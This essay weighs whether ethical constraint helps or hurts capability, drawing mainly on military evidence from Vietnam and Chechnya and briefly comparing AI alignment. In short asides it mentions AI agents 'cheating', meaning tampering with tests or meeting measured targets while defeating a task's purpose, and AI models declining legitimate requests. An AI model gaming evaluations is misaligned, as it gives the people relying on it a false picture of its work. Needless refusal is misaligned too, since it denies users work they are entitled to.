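# Does ethical constraint raise or lower capability? Evidence from armies and from AI systems

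## The question, the key terms and how an effect could be measured

Soldiers in most armies fight under moral rules. They may not shoot prisoners, torture captives or burn a village to punish its residents, even if a commander believes this would help win. Officers, lawyers and politicians have long disagreed about whether such rules make an army fight better or worse. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now train their systems to refuse some requests and keep to certain values, and people similarly disagree about whether this training makes the systems less capable.

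In both disputes, an *ethical constraint* is a rule or trained disposition that rules out some actions because they wrong someone, even though those actions look effective. *Capability* is how well an army or an AI system achieves the goals others set for it.

The most general constraint on armies is the *law of war*, the treaties and customs that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. It is also called international humanitarian law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it as a set of rules that limits the effects of armed conflict for humanitarian reasons. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps manual *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (2019) summarizes it in ten rules for ordinary soldiers. They include fighting only enemy combatants, disarming enemies who surrender and handing them over, caring for the wounded of both sides, and destroying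 no more than the mission requires.

Human Rights Watch (2026) defines *rules of engagement* as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has made them a political issue by calling them "stupid". Planners and military lawyers write them for a particular operation in a long document, which may be condensed onto a pocket card for soldiers. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* explains that the document combines national policy, conditions on the ground and the law of war. The law sets a fixed minimum of restraint, but policy and conditions vary, so a commander may allow troops to fire on sight in one war and demand much more caution in another. Evidence about strict rules of engagement is therefore evidence about restraint beyond what the law requires, and it doesn't show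 what would happen if an army broke the law.

In AI systems, the constraint is usually a disposition that training produces. Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast body of text. They then train it further to be helpful and to stay within limits. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values its developers intend. If alignment lowers capability, researchers call the loss an *alignment tax* and usually look for it in test scores.

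### Three views

People who think that constraint lowers capability can point to what the rules demand. An army has to guard and feed its prisoners, treat enemy wounded in order of need and take precautions before it attacks near civilians. Just Security, while defending the rules, conceded that such duties can drain a unit's resources, slow its advance, deny it an efficient weapon or expose it to more risk. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Has international law undermined regulation of warfare?* puts American spending on compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's argument that states have stopped declaring war because a formal declaration commits them to the full set of rules.

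If Fazal is right, governments at least believe that the rules burden them. But some of the burdens on the blog's list, such as damage to reputation and the prosecution of individuals, fall on states that break the rules, so they are poor evidence that keeping the rules makes an army weaker.

*The Moral Disorder of Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Purity*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, presents a stronger version of the view that ethical constraint lowers capability. It argues that the most restrictive provisions of the law of war, those a state could not observe without destroying itself, can fully bind only the unjust aggressor and not the state defending itself. The argument is about whom the law should bind, and it assumes that following the rules can lose a war, which the other camps doubt.

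The view that constraint adds to capability has considerable official support. The US Department of Defense (2015) wrote in the foreword to its law of war manual that the self-control soldiers need to obey the law under stress is the same discipline an army needs to win. Ney (2020), then the department's chief lawyer, listed three practical benefits of compliance: it reinforces military effectiveness, helps to keep public support, and can encourage the enemy to follow the rules too. These statements of doctrine come from an institution that wants its soldiers to obey the law whether or not doing so is useful, so they are better evidence of what American forces teach than of what happens in battle.

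Schmitt and Jensen (2026), in *Law as “Friction”*, argue that assessments of war which treat compliance with international law merely as a constraint systematically misjudge its effects. Even if they are right, it may still be unclear whether a corrected assessment would show that compliance raises or lowers capability overall.

Another view is that ethical constraint and capability are largely independent, because numbers, equipment, training and terrain decide most battles and the rules may rarely restrict what an army would otherwise do. This view has some merit. The Department of Defense foreword is usually read as claiming that law helps, but it also makes the more modest claim, consistent with independence, that the law "poses no obstacle to fighting well and prevailing" because states wrote it to fit their military doctrine. The rule of proportionality, for instance, forbids an attack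 only where the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so it permits more harm as the advantage grows. The ban on killing prisoners makes no such allowance, so evidence is needed to show that it leaves capability unaffected.

### The argument from a smaller set of choices

The cost view has a mathematical core, and it is short enough to state in full. Let A be the set of all actions open to a commander. Let C be the part of A that the rules permit, and let V(a) be how far an action *a* advances the goal. Then:

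max { V(a) : a in C } ≤ max { V(a) : a in A }

In words, the best permitted action cannot beat the best action overall. Every action in C is also in A, so a commander with a free hand could have chosen the best permitted action too. The two sides are equal when at least one of the best actions overall is permitted. Otherwise the constraint lowers the best achievable result, though the inequality doesn't show by how much. Likewise, an AI system that may not tamper with the test it is taking cannot outscore the best that a system free to tamper could do.

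The inequality is correct, but it may not describe an army. It assumes that a single chooser takes the best action in each set, and that the scale used to compare those actions measures the right thing and does not change with the rules. If any of these assumptions fails, the side with fewer options may do better.

Frightened and exhausted people do not reliably choose the best action. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog observes that history is full of violence that served no political end and came from emotion or undisciplined soldiers. For people who choose badly, a rule that forbids an option raises the average result of their actions whenever what they do instead turns out better. This is likely for options that tempt angry people and seldom help, such as torture or revenge. But stress can also lead a soldier to apply the rule too widely and hold fire against a real attacker,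 much as an AI model may decline a legitimate request. Whether the rule helps depends on how common and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The rules may also change the scale, because other people react to a known policy. Enemies decide whether to surrender, and civilians decide whether to inform, partly based on what they expect to happen to them. The value of storming a position therefore depends partly on how the attacker has treated prisoners before.

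A small example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the result. An army has surrounded an enemy unit. If the unit fights on, the army suffers 30 casualties in the assault. If the unit surrenders and the army keeps the prisoners safe, guarding and feeding them ties up men and transport, a burden we count as equal to 4 casualties. If the army kills its prisoners instead, the burden is zero. Suppose the unit has a 60% chance of surrendering when its soldiers believe prisoners are safe, and a 20% chance when they do not.

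| The army's policy (invented figures) | Chance of surrender | Expected cost in casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Kills prisoners, and the enemy knows it | 20% | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.0 |
| Keeps prisoners safe, and the enemy believes it | 60% | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 30 = 14.4 |
| Keeps prisoners safe, but the enemy does not believe it | 20% | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.8 |

With these numbers, the army that may not kill prisoners does much better if the enemy believes it will spare them. Restraint breaks even if the chance of surrender rises only from 20% to about 23%. But if the enemy has not heard of the policy, or takes it for a trick, restraint is a small net loss.

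Once the prisoners are disarmed, killing them would save the army the equivalent of 4 casualties. Someone who looks only at that moment will always see the rule as purely a disadvantage, because the benefit came earlier, when the enemy soldiers decided to surrender. A commander without the rule could also choose to spare prisoners, but the enemy would know that he could change his mind once they had given up their weapons. Economists call this a commitment problem. A rule that really binds the commander makes his promise believable, which is why having fewer options can be better than having more.

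An army also consists of many thousands of people, some of whom want loot, revenge or an easy life, so it does not choose as one person would. A commander who allows soldiers to burn houses when it is tactically useful also gives an excuse to the soldier who burns one out of hatred. Telford Taylor, a Nuremberg prosecutor quoted in the U.S. Army and Marine Corps handbook, held that war obliges soldiers to kill for reasons of state but does not license them to kill for personal reasons. He feared that troops who never learn this distinction may lose their sense of it for life. On this view, constraining soldiers can increase what their commander is able to do. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) similarly describes rules of engagement as a formal control system that ties decisions about force to strategy, law and the management of escalation. But an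 officer who enforces an unpopular rule may lose some of his men's goodwill and may have to punish good fighters.

Finally, V may measure the wrong thing. Headquarters can count enemy dead or ground taken more easily than loyalty to a government. A force free to use any means may raise those counts in ways that set back the purpose of the war. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can do something similar by *cheating*, which means meeting a task's measured target by breaking its rules or defeating its purpose. An agent that cheats scores as more capable, even though the person who wanted the work done may get nothing useful from it.

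So the inequality holds, but whether ethical constraint raises or lowers capability remains open. The answer depends on how often a forbidden action is really the best one and how strongly enemies and civilians react.

### Obedience, restraint and fairness in the ranks

People in this debate use "discipline" to mean at least three things. One is obedience, meaning that soldiers do what their superiors order. Another is restraint towards prisoners, civilians and the enemy's wounded. A third is fair treatment within the ranks, which includes giving soldiers their food and pay, punishing them justly, and treating men of every origin alike.

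Obedience, restraint and good treatment of one's own soldiers can occur in any combination. Soldiers who shoot prisoners on command are obedient but unrestrained, while a soldier who refuses the order shows restraint by disobeying. An army can treat its own men well and massacre the people whose land it occupies. The Department of Defense equates self-control under the law with the good order that wins battles, which treats restraint and obedience as the same thing. That claim needs evidence. A study finding that obedient armies win would not show whether merciful armies do.

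Why soldiers obey also matters. *Normative discipline* means that soldiers keep to ethical rules because others have taught them, led them and held them to those rules. *Coercive discipline* means that soldiers obey because they fear punishment by their own side. Only normative discipline is an ethical constraint in the sense used here, and an army may rely on coercion because its soldiers have little other reason to stay. Some people worry that moral scruples weaken obedience. In an essay excerpted in Global Military Justice Reform's *Reforming military obedience* (2026), the legal scholar Ellen Nohle replies that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for comrades and superiors, not because the law compels them, and that ordinary people tend to obey too readily. If so, a wider right to refuse unlawful orders would probably do little harm to an army's fighting power, though this is not evidence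 that restraint makes soldiers fight harder.

### Winning battles and winning wars

Capability also has to be divided into battlefield performance and strategic success. *Battlefield performance* is how well an army fights. Analysts judge it by the losses it inflicts and suffers, by desertion and by cohesion, which is how well units hold together under fire. *Strategic success* means achieving the political aim of the war. An army can perform well in battle without achieving that aim. Schmitt (2026), in *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, judges that the strategic design of the American campaign against Iran was deficient from the start, and skilful flying does not correct a deficient strategy.

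The gap tends to be widest in *counterinsurgency*, a war by a government or its allies against armed rebels who live among civilians. The civilians know who the rebels are and where they sleep, and they can tell the government or keep quiet and feed the rebels. A government may kill fighters in a bombardment and still lose the district. Restraint may also lead to more soldiers' deaths in a firefight but win cooperation months later, so two honest observers using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about the same order. American doctrine allows for this. According to Just Security, its principles of war include legitimacy, which is how right an operation seems to people at home, in the war zone and abroad.

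Strategic success is the harder of the two to study because wars are few, they differ in many ways, and governments change their aims partway through. Most of the careful research therefore measures something in between, such as the number of insurgent attacks near a village in the following months. That is closer to the political aim than a body count, but a drop in attacks near a village does not show that the war has been won.

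### Why simple comparisons mislead

Scoring armies for restraint and checking which ones won would not by itself settle the question, because a correlation between restraint and victory could arise in several ways.

If brutal armies lose more often, brutality may have hurt them, but armies also turn to brutality when they are losing, because their supplies run out, their officers die and their governments grow desperate. This is *reverse causation*: the outcome produces the supposed cause. If restrained armies win more often, the reason may be wealth. Rich states can afford accurate weapons, prison camps and military lawyers, and they can also afford more aircraft than the enemy has. Restraint and victory would then go together even if neither affected the other. The bias can also make brutality look effective, because a strong army that expects an easy win and fears no retaliation may see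 little reason to hold back.

Statistical adjustment helps to some extent because it lets a researcher compare armies of similar wealth and size. But it can only account for differences that someone has recorded, and nobody has good figures for how desperate armies were.

A *natural experiment* avoids much of this. In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule exposes some people or places to something and spares others, so a researcher can compare the groups fairly. If something close to a lottery decides which of two similar villages an army shells, the villages do not differ systematically in how many rebels they held beforehand. A later difference in rebel attacks is then hard to explain except by the shelling. The strength of the evidence depends on how close the process was to a lottery, so that is the first thing to check in each case.

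Even a good natural experiment usually shows only the effect of an act of violence in one place over weeks or months, whereas the policy question is about a rule that covers a whole army for years. In the invented surrender example, the benefit of restraint came from the reputation of the army as a whole. If a researcher compared two battalions of that army, one gentle and one harsh, and the enemy could not tell them apart, both would receive the same number of surrenders. The researcher would find no benefit from restraint but would still observe the burden of guarding prisoners. The designs that best rule out reverse causation therefore tend to miss effects that spread from one unit or village to its neighbours.

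The effect of ethical constraint is easier to isolate in AI systems than in armies. Researchers can take two copies of the same model, give safety training to only one and set both the same tasks, whereas an army can't be copied. They still face the problem of how to score the results.

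## Vietnam: bombing decided by rounded scores, and two commands compared

During the Vietnam War, the United States and the government of South Vietnam fought the Viet Cong, communist insurgents who lived among the rural population and were backed by North Vietnam. American forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. Planners chose targets partly by a computer-generated security score, and rounding in that score exposed some places to more bombing than others that were almost identical. Dell and Querubin (2017) used this as a natural experiment in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*.

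Senior Americans expected the bombing to work. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that reprisals would deter guerrilla war by punishing it more heavily. Others hoped that bombing would drive peasants into cities and refugee camps, where the government could control them more easily. Sceptics replied that the Viet Cong were hard to find, that bombs would hit civilians instead, and that the survivors might join the insurgents.

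The law of war forbade deliberate attacks on civilians, but the American rules of engagement let troops attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. Troops could also target a village for feeding the Viet Cong, but then they were supposed to warn the residents and, whenever possible, get a South Vietnamese official's approval. In a later survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19% said that the chain of command had followed the rules carefully before November 1969, when the public learned that American soldiers had massacred villagers at My Lai. The effects of bombing near villages therefore give some idea of how much a stricter rule would have helped or hurt the American war effort.

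### How the score worked

A Vietnamese hamlet was a cluster of houses, and a village usually contained several. From 1967, American advisers graded each hamlet's security from A to E based on their own impressions. In July 1969 they began answering 169 standard questions about security, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade.

The computer divided most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it began by treating the hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then revised these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An answer that was common in secure hamlets and rare in insecure ones raised the probability of A. With p standing for the final probability of each class, the score for the group was:

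s = 5p(A) + 4p(B) + 3p(C) + 2p(D) + 1p(E)

A hamlet with a 60% chance of being an A, a 30% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being a C would score 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. The computer rounded each of the 19 scores to the nearest whole number and then combined them, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. To combine two scores, it averaged them and rounded down.

Dell and Querubin illustrate this with a simplified case that has only two groups of questions. One hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.49, which round to 5 and 4. The average is 4.5, which the computer rounds down to 4, a B. A neighbouring hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.5, which both round to 5, so it gets an A because one score is 0.01 higher.

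Planners saw only the grade, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. They also considered other information, such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, but the grade still affected the chance of a strike. A hamlet that barely earned an A had about a 5% chance of being hit in a given month, and one that barely missed it had about a 10% chance. A hamlet that barely earned a D had about a 55% chance, and one that barely missed it had a nearly 75% chance. The border between C and D was the only one where the grade seemed not to matter.

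Nobody could easily have pushed a hamlet's score to one side of a rounding threshold on purpose, because the advisers in the field did not know the probabilities that the computer used. These were secret and rather arbitrary. For one group of questions, the designers surveyed officers, whose replies varied so much that the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. An earlier version of the study, Dell and Querubin (2016), adds that an officer's probabilities often did not sum to one.

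### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from old computer tapes and compared hamlets just below a rounding cutoff with hamlets just above it. In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery fire near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets just below, against an average of 28%. The gap lasted until the Americans withdrew, averaging 4.4 points. It persisted partly because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and brought more bombing.

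To estimate the effect of the bombing itself, they divided the difference in outcomes across the borders by the difference in bombing. They then scaled the result to a move from no bombing to the average amount, a strike in 26% of months.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | up 27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | up 25 points |
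| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | up 15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | up 9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | down 25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | down 21 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | down 16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic organizations | 29% | down 13 points |

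The guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so an increase in them means that more local people were fighting for the Viet Cong, not just that units had moved in from elsewhere. The damage to taxation and schools matters too, because the Americans wanted to leave behind a South Vietnamese state that could survive without them. The bombing also didn't produce the hoped-for mass movement to the cities. Its estimated effect on hamlet population was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

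The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The standard error on the guerrilla-squad estimate implies a 95% range of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the estimate for attacks narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The borders between rounded scores created a difference in bombing of about 4 points, and the figures extrapolate from that to a difference of 26 points, which is reasonable only if each extra strike does about as much harm as the last.

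Dell and Querubin's tests supported the comparison. Before grading, hamlets on either side of a border between grades had similar amounts of bombing and Viet Cong activity. The best check comes from a 1969 pilot, in which the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners. During the pilot, hamlets just below a border were not bombed more than those just above it, which suggests that no hidden difference was attracting bombs to them. Ground troops, naval forces and development teams did not follow the grades, so the later differences probably come from the bombing.

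Bombing that failed in the hamlets it hit could still have worked overall, because villagers who saw a neighbouring village burn might have turned against the Viet Cong. Dell and Querubin looked for such effects within 10 kilometres and within the Viet Cong's own administrative districts. They found little effect on neighbours, and what there was tended to go in the same direction as the effect on the bombed hamlets. This partly answers the worry that local comparisons miss a policy's wider effects, although it can't rule out a nationwide effect, such as a general fear or hatred of Americans.

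The advisers who graded hamlets also reported many of the outcomes, and they might have exaggerated enemy activity in bombed places to justify the bombing. But military records show that American units fought more often near heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on, and in separate opinion surveys, residents of hamlets just below a rounding cutoff reported more Viet Cong terrorism.

### A second study of the bombing

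Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, had already reached the same conclusion by a different method. For each of more than 10,000 hamlets, they counted the bombing missions that struck within 2 kilometres in September 1969 and looked at who controlled the hamlet in July and December.

Aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control. To keep this difference from distorting the results, Kocher and colleagues compared bombed and unbombed hamlets that had started at the same level of control. Of the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51% of the unbombed ones. Of those that started under moderate Viet Cong control, 39% of the bombed hamlets had moved towards the government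 by December, compared with about half of the unbombed ones.

Aircraft may still have gone where the government was about to lose ground anyway. To address this, Kocher and colleagues used control in July and August to predict bombing in September, then tested whether the predicted bombing affected control in December, holding control in September constant. The method works only if control in July and August had no other effect on control in December. Dell and Querubin think this unlikely, and they seem to be right, because a hamlet that the Viet Cong had held all summer may have had a stronger underground organization than one they had just taken, even if both had the same rating in September. Another test matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones and gave the same result, but it could account only for recorded differences. Kocher and colleagues name the activity of ground troops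 as the most worrying omission.

Their study is therefore weaker evidence about cause, but it measures success better. Dell and Querubin count attacks among their outcomes, and few attacks can mean either that the insurgents have been beaten or that they hold the place too firmly to need to attack. Control of a hamlet is closer to what both sides were fighting for. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use ratings from the same American advisers, but they cover different months and have different weaknesses.

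Kocher and colleagues' explanation is that bombs of that period could not be aimed only at villagers who helped the Viet Cong, so staying out of the insurgency gave little protection. Joining might even have been safer, because fighters were harder to find and kill than farmers. Anger probably mattered too. Dell and Querubin give it more weight than economic hardship because bombing seems to have harmed the local economy less, and later, than it harmed security, although their economic data are poor.

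### The Marines and the Army

Dell and Querubin also compared two American services that fought the same enemy in neighbouring regions. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions from 1965 until March 1970, and the Army commanded the next region to the south.

The Marines put small units into villages to work alongside local militias. They built schools and markets, provided medical care and avoided heavy weapons that might hurt the people they were protecting. The Army relied on large search-and-destroy raids backed by artillery and aircraft. The historian Austin Long, whose work Dell and Querubin summarize, studied districts where the Army took over from the Marines in 1967. The Army fired far more shells there than the Marines had, even on days without enemy contact, and people became refugees five times as fast. Eighty-eight percent of the Army's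 rounds there were "harassment and interdiction" fire, which means shelling an area where the enemy might be without a specific target.

Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the border between the two regions. On the Marine side, the chance of an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points lower, and the chance of a Viet Cong attack on the hamlet was 48 points lower. These figures estimate the jump at the border itself, so they can exceed the averages for the whole strip, which are about a third. Health care and schooling were also better on the Marine side. But the Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides, and the number of soldiers killed did not clearly differ.

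People in the Marine region were also 16 points more likely to say that they liked the Americans and 38 points more likely to call their presence beneficial. But only 13 of the surveyed hamlets lay within 25 kilometres of the border, so the comparison had to include places up to 100 kilometres away, where much else could differ. Some respondents may also have told interviewers what they thought the authorities wanted to hear.

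This is weaker evidence than the bombing study because a provincial border is a poor substitute for random assignment. The two sides had similar terrain and, before the Marines arrived, similar rates of Viet Cong attack, but the Marine side had more roads and, it seems, more old colonial military posts. Marine officers could also stay in combat posts for their whole year, while Army officers spent six months in them, so Marine officers may have learned more. And the Marines combined restraint with clinics, schools and a constant presence in the village, so the comparison can't show how much the restraint contributed. If the results came mainly from having troops live in the village, an order to fire less would have achieved little on its own.

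### Better tactics, not better soldiers

Both comparisons set heavy firepower against restraint as strategies, and neither measures the soldiers' ethics. The crews who struck a hamlet graded B were no less scrupulous than those who left one graded A alone. The Marines may have held their fire largely because their doctrine treated restraint as effective. A 1940 Marine manual advised seeking "decisive results with the least application of force" in small wars.

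The bombing study is still relevant to the argument that constraint lowers capability by leaving fewer choices. American planners were free to bomb near villages, and the strikes they made there strengthened their enemy on average. A rule against those strikes would have raised American capability, unless the planners had replaced them with something worse.

That conclusion applies only to strikes that depended on the hamlet's grade. Planners would have bombed a known headquarters whatever grade the nearby hamlet had, so the estimates do not apply to strikes based on good intelligence. A ban on all bombing might have had different effects. The conclusion may not hold in other wars either. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya was followed by fewer insurgent attacks, and other researchers linked civilian casualties to later violence in Afghanistan but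 not in Iraq.

The results also don't show that restraint would have won the war. Kocher and colleagues suggest that more bombing would probably have hastened the communist victory, but they measured control of hamlets over a few months. South Vietnam fell in 1975 to a conventional offensive by the North Vietnamese army, which better control of the villages might not have stopped. Dell and Querubin are more careful and leave open whether even the Marine approach was better than staying out of Vietnam.

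### The body count

The Army had its own measure of success, the *body count*, its tally of enemy dead. This had some logic, because American strategists wanted to reach a "crossover point" at which the Viet Cong lost people through death and defection faster than they could recruit. But the body count left out recruitment, so a strike that killed five guerrillas and led ten villagers to join them would be recorded as a success. The count also depended on soldiers to say which of the dead had been enemies, and the soldiers had reason to overcount.

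Operation Speedy Express shows how badly the measure could mislead. From December 1968 to May 1969, the Army's Ninth Infantry Division fought the Viet Cong in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated rice-growing area. The Vietnam War Commemoration's official American history, *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, reports nearly 11,000 enemy casualties, almost 750 captured weapons and about 270 American dead. The journalist Nick Turse gives the exact figures as 10,899 reported enemy dead and 748 weapons, or between 14 and 15 dead per weapon.

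Army officials attributed the gap to swampy ground and to the number of fights that took place at night or involved aircraft. This is somewhat plausible, since a helicopter crew that kills a guerrilla in the dark is unlikely to land and look for a rifle. The American command also argued in 1971 that many of the dead were guerrillas who had carried no weapon.

But *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) presents evidence that a large share of the dead were civilians. Edwin Deagle, an officer in the division, calculated that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40% of the weapons. That imbalance is hard to explain by swamps alone. A provincial hospital in the area treated 1,882 civilians for war injuries during the operation, and American fire caused 76% of those injuries. One American official told reporters at the time that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians.

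Turse also describes letters that an anonymous sergeant sent to the Army's leaders in 1970 and 1971. The sergeant wrote that helicopters would hover over a farmer until he panicked and ran, and that the crew would then shoot him for running. He added that when units had to explain why the dead had no weapons, they reported that bullets had destroyed the weapons or that the weapons had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty. The pressure for a high count thus encouraged soldiers both to kill people who were not enemies and to lie about whom they had killed.

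In response to the letter, the Army's acting general counsel commissioned an internal review from a Vietnam veteran, who agreed with the sergeant. He wrote that where promotion, leave and medals depended on the body count, the temptation to kill indiscriminately, or at least to label every dead Vietnamese an enemy, would seem "practically irresistible". Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, whom Dell and Querubin cite, found that similar incentives led soldiers in Colombia to kill civilians.

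Much of Turse's case rests on letters, interviews and memories, and no court tested it. The Army closed its inquiry in 1971 without any record that investigators had spoken to the man they believed to be the sergeant. Ira Hunt, one of the division's senior officers, denied that troops had shot civilians to raise the count. The number of civilians among the dead is therefore unknown, but several officers who served under the division's commander, Julian Ewell, described pressure from above, as did enlisted men.

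The Ninth Division was exceptionally capable by the Army's own measure. In March 1969 it reported 76 enemy dead for every American killed, when the usual American ratio was about ten to one. Ewell received a larger command the following month. An officer who made his men identify people before shooting would have reported fewer kills and looked like a worse commander, regardless of his actual effect on the Viet Cong.

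## Chechnya: shelled and unshelled villages

The strongest quantitative evidence that unrestrained force can work comes from Chechnya, a republic in Russia's North Caucasus where a war between Russian troops and Chechen rebels began in 1999. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared villages that Russian artillery shelled with similar villages it did not shell. In the 90 days after the shelling, insurgent attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others.

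Most scholars had expected the opposite. Lyall cites a review that lists at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which governments punished whole communities and provoked more violence. But much of this evidence came from people who had joined a rebellion after soldiers harmed them, and researchers seldom counted those who stayed home out of fear. Before-and-after figures can mislead too. After German troops razed the Soviet village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. The increase came from bands splitting up, because German violence had made large groups too dangerous.

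### 159 artillery strikes

By the spring of 2000 the rebels had given up open battle. They fought on in 70 to 80 small groups, using mines and hit-and-run attacks against nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey. Lyall studied 159 artillery strikes from two Russian bases, Shali and Khankala, between June 2000 and December 2005. The guns could reach 147 settlements. They hit 73 at least once and never hit the other 74. The strikes killed at least 265 people, wounded 368, and damaged or destroyed at least 583 buildings and farms.

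Shali accounted for 71% of the shelling. Its crews followed a doctrine of harassment and interdiction, as the US Army had in Vietnam, and fired at random intervals on random days so that rebels could never travel safely. Lyall attributes the fire from Khankala mainly to drunkenness and accidents. Russian prosecutors brought cases against soldiers who had fired artillery while drunk, and one commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells", claim their combat pay and start drinking again. If these accounts are right, rebel activity in a village had little to do with whether it was shelled.

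Lyall paired each strike with a similar village that was not shelled at the time. The villages in each pair were similar in population, poverty, altitude, religious brotherhood, distance from other settlements, whether they had a Russian garrison, and which rebel leader was active in the district. They also had similar numbers of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps (troops sealing off and searching a village) in the 90 days before the strike. For example, Lyall paired Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people that the Russians shelled on 5 June 2005, with Guni, which had 710. Neither had a garrison, and neither had seen an attack or a sweep in those 90 days.

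| Average number of insurgent attacks | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Paired unshelled villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −0.61 − (−0.10) = −0.51 attacks per strike, or 24% of the original 2.11. This method, called *difference in differences*, removes any permanent difference between the two groups of villages and any trend that affected both equally, such as the general decline of the insurgency in those years.

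Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a 95% range of 28 to 136. The shelled villages had seen 336 attacks before the strikes, so that range is equivalent to a reduction of 8% to 40%. At the usual death rate per attack, the shelling saved about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. It killed nearly four times as many people. A commander who counted only his own losses would still have had a reason to keep firing, though Lyall calls such attacks morally abhorrent and notes that they are war crimes.

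Deadlier shelling did not provoke more retaliation within the 90 days. Strikes that killed or wounded someone were associated with fewer later attacks, but the number of casualties had no clear relationship with later attacks, and neither did property damage or repeated shelling. So there is little evidence that the Russians would have gained more by killing more people, although Lyall warns that he had too few strikes to test this well.

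Lyall proposes that shelling can turn villagers against the rebels, whom they blame for drawing fire. Rebels who depend on the village for food and shelter may then have to hold back. He had no data on recruitment or on what villagers told the rebels, so this is a conjecture. The attacks may also have fallen simply because guerrillas found it harder to move around.

### Was the shelling really random?

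Lyall points out that the strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week. This counts against the idea that crews fired mostly on payday and that villagers learned to hide, but an officer who chose his targets carefully could also have fired equally often on every day. Stronger evidence against careful targeting is that none of eight village characteristics, taken one at a time, did much to predict which villages the guns would hit. The best predictor was altitude, which scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

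Still, the typical shelled village was about 40% larger than the typical unshelled one. Lyall also accepts that Russian officers might have known things about particular villages that he didn't, so he paired villages that had seen similar recent violence. He concedes that, because of this pairing, his study isn't strictly a natural experiment.

Some of the fire was a response to the rebels. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, relayed a news report about the village of Gekhi, where rebels killed one soldier and wounded three. The army called in artillery on the rebels' supposed escape route, and more than 20 shells exploded in the village in the middle of the night. Residents said that the soldiers responsible were all drunk.

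If many strikes followed rebel attacks in this way, Lyall's estimate may be too large. A village shelled just after an unusual burst of rebel attacks would probably have had fewer attacks afterward anyway. Pairing it with an unshelled village that had as many attacks reduces this problem, but does not remove it if the unshelled village was always that violent.

Indiscriminate violence also followed a pattern across districts. Siroky and Dzutsati (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back*, found that from 2000 to 2011 Russian forces used it more in North Caucasus districts that were forested and ethnically homogeneous, where informants were hard to find. Lyall did not pair villages by forest cover. But forest cover hardly changes within 180 days, so it would distort his result only if attacks in wooded areas were already falling faster for some other reason. The shelling was probably less random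 than Lyall suggests, but none of this is a good reason to think that it increased attacks in the first three months.

### Fighters who moved or waited

The rebels might have left a shelled village and attacked from somewhere else, so Lyall checked the settlements within 5 kilometres of each shelled village and its unshelled pair. Attacks near the shelled villages fell from an average of 1.55 to 1.43, and attacks near the unshelled ones fell from 1.72 to 1.62. The two declines are statistically indistinguishable, so the violence does not seem to have moved to nearby settlements. Most rebel groups were based in a single village and seldom joined others for raids, which makes longer moves less likely. But the test would not detect fighters who went 20 kilometres away or crossed into another republic.

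They might also have waited before attacking. Lyall found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks and that very few first attacks came after day 75, so he concluded that a longer window would add little. This does not fully answer the objection, because a village could have one attack in the first two weeks and many more the next year, and an analysis of first attacks would miss the later ones.

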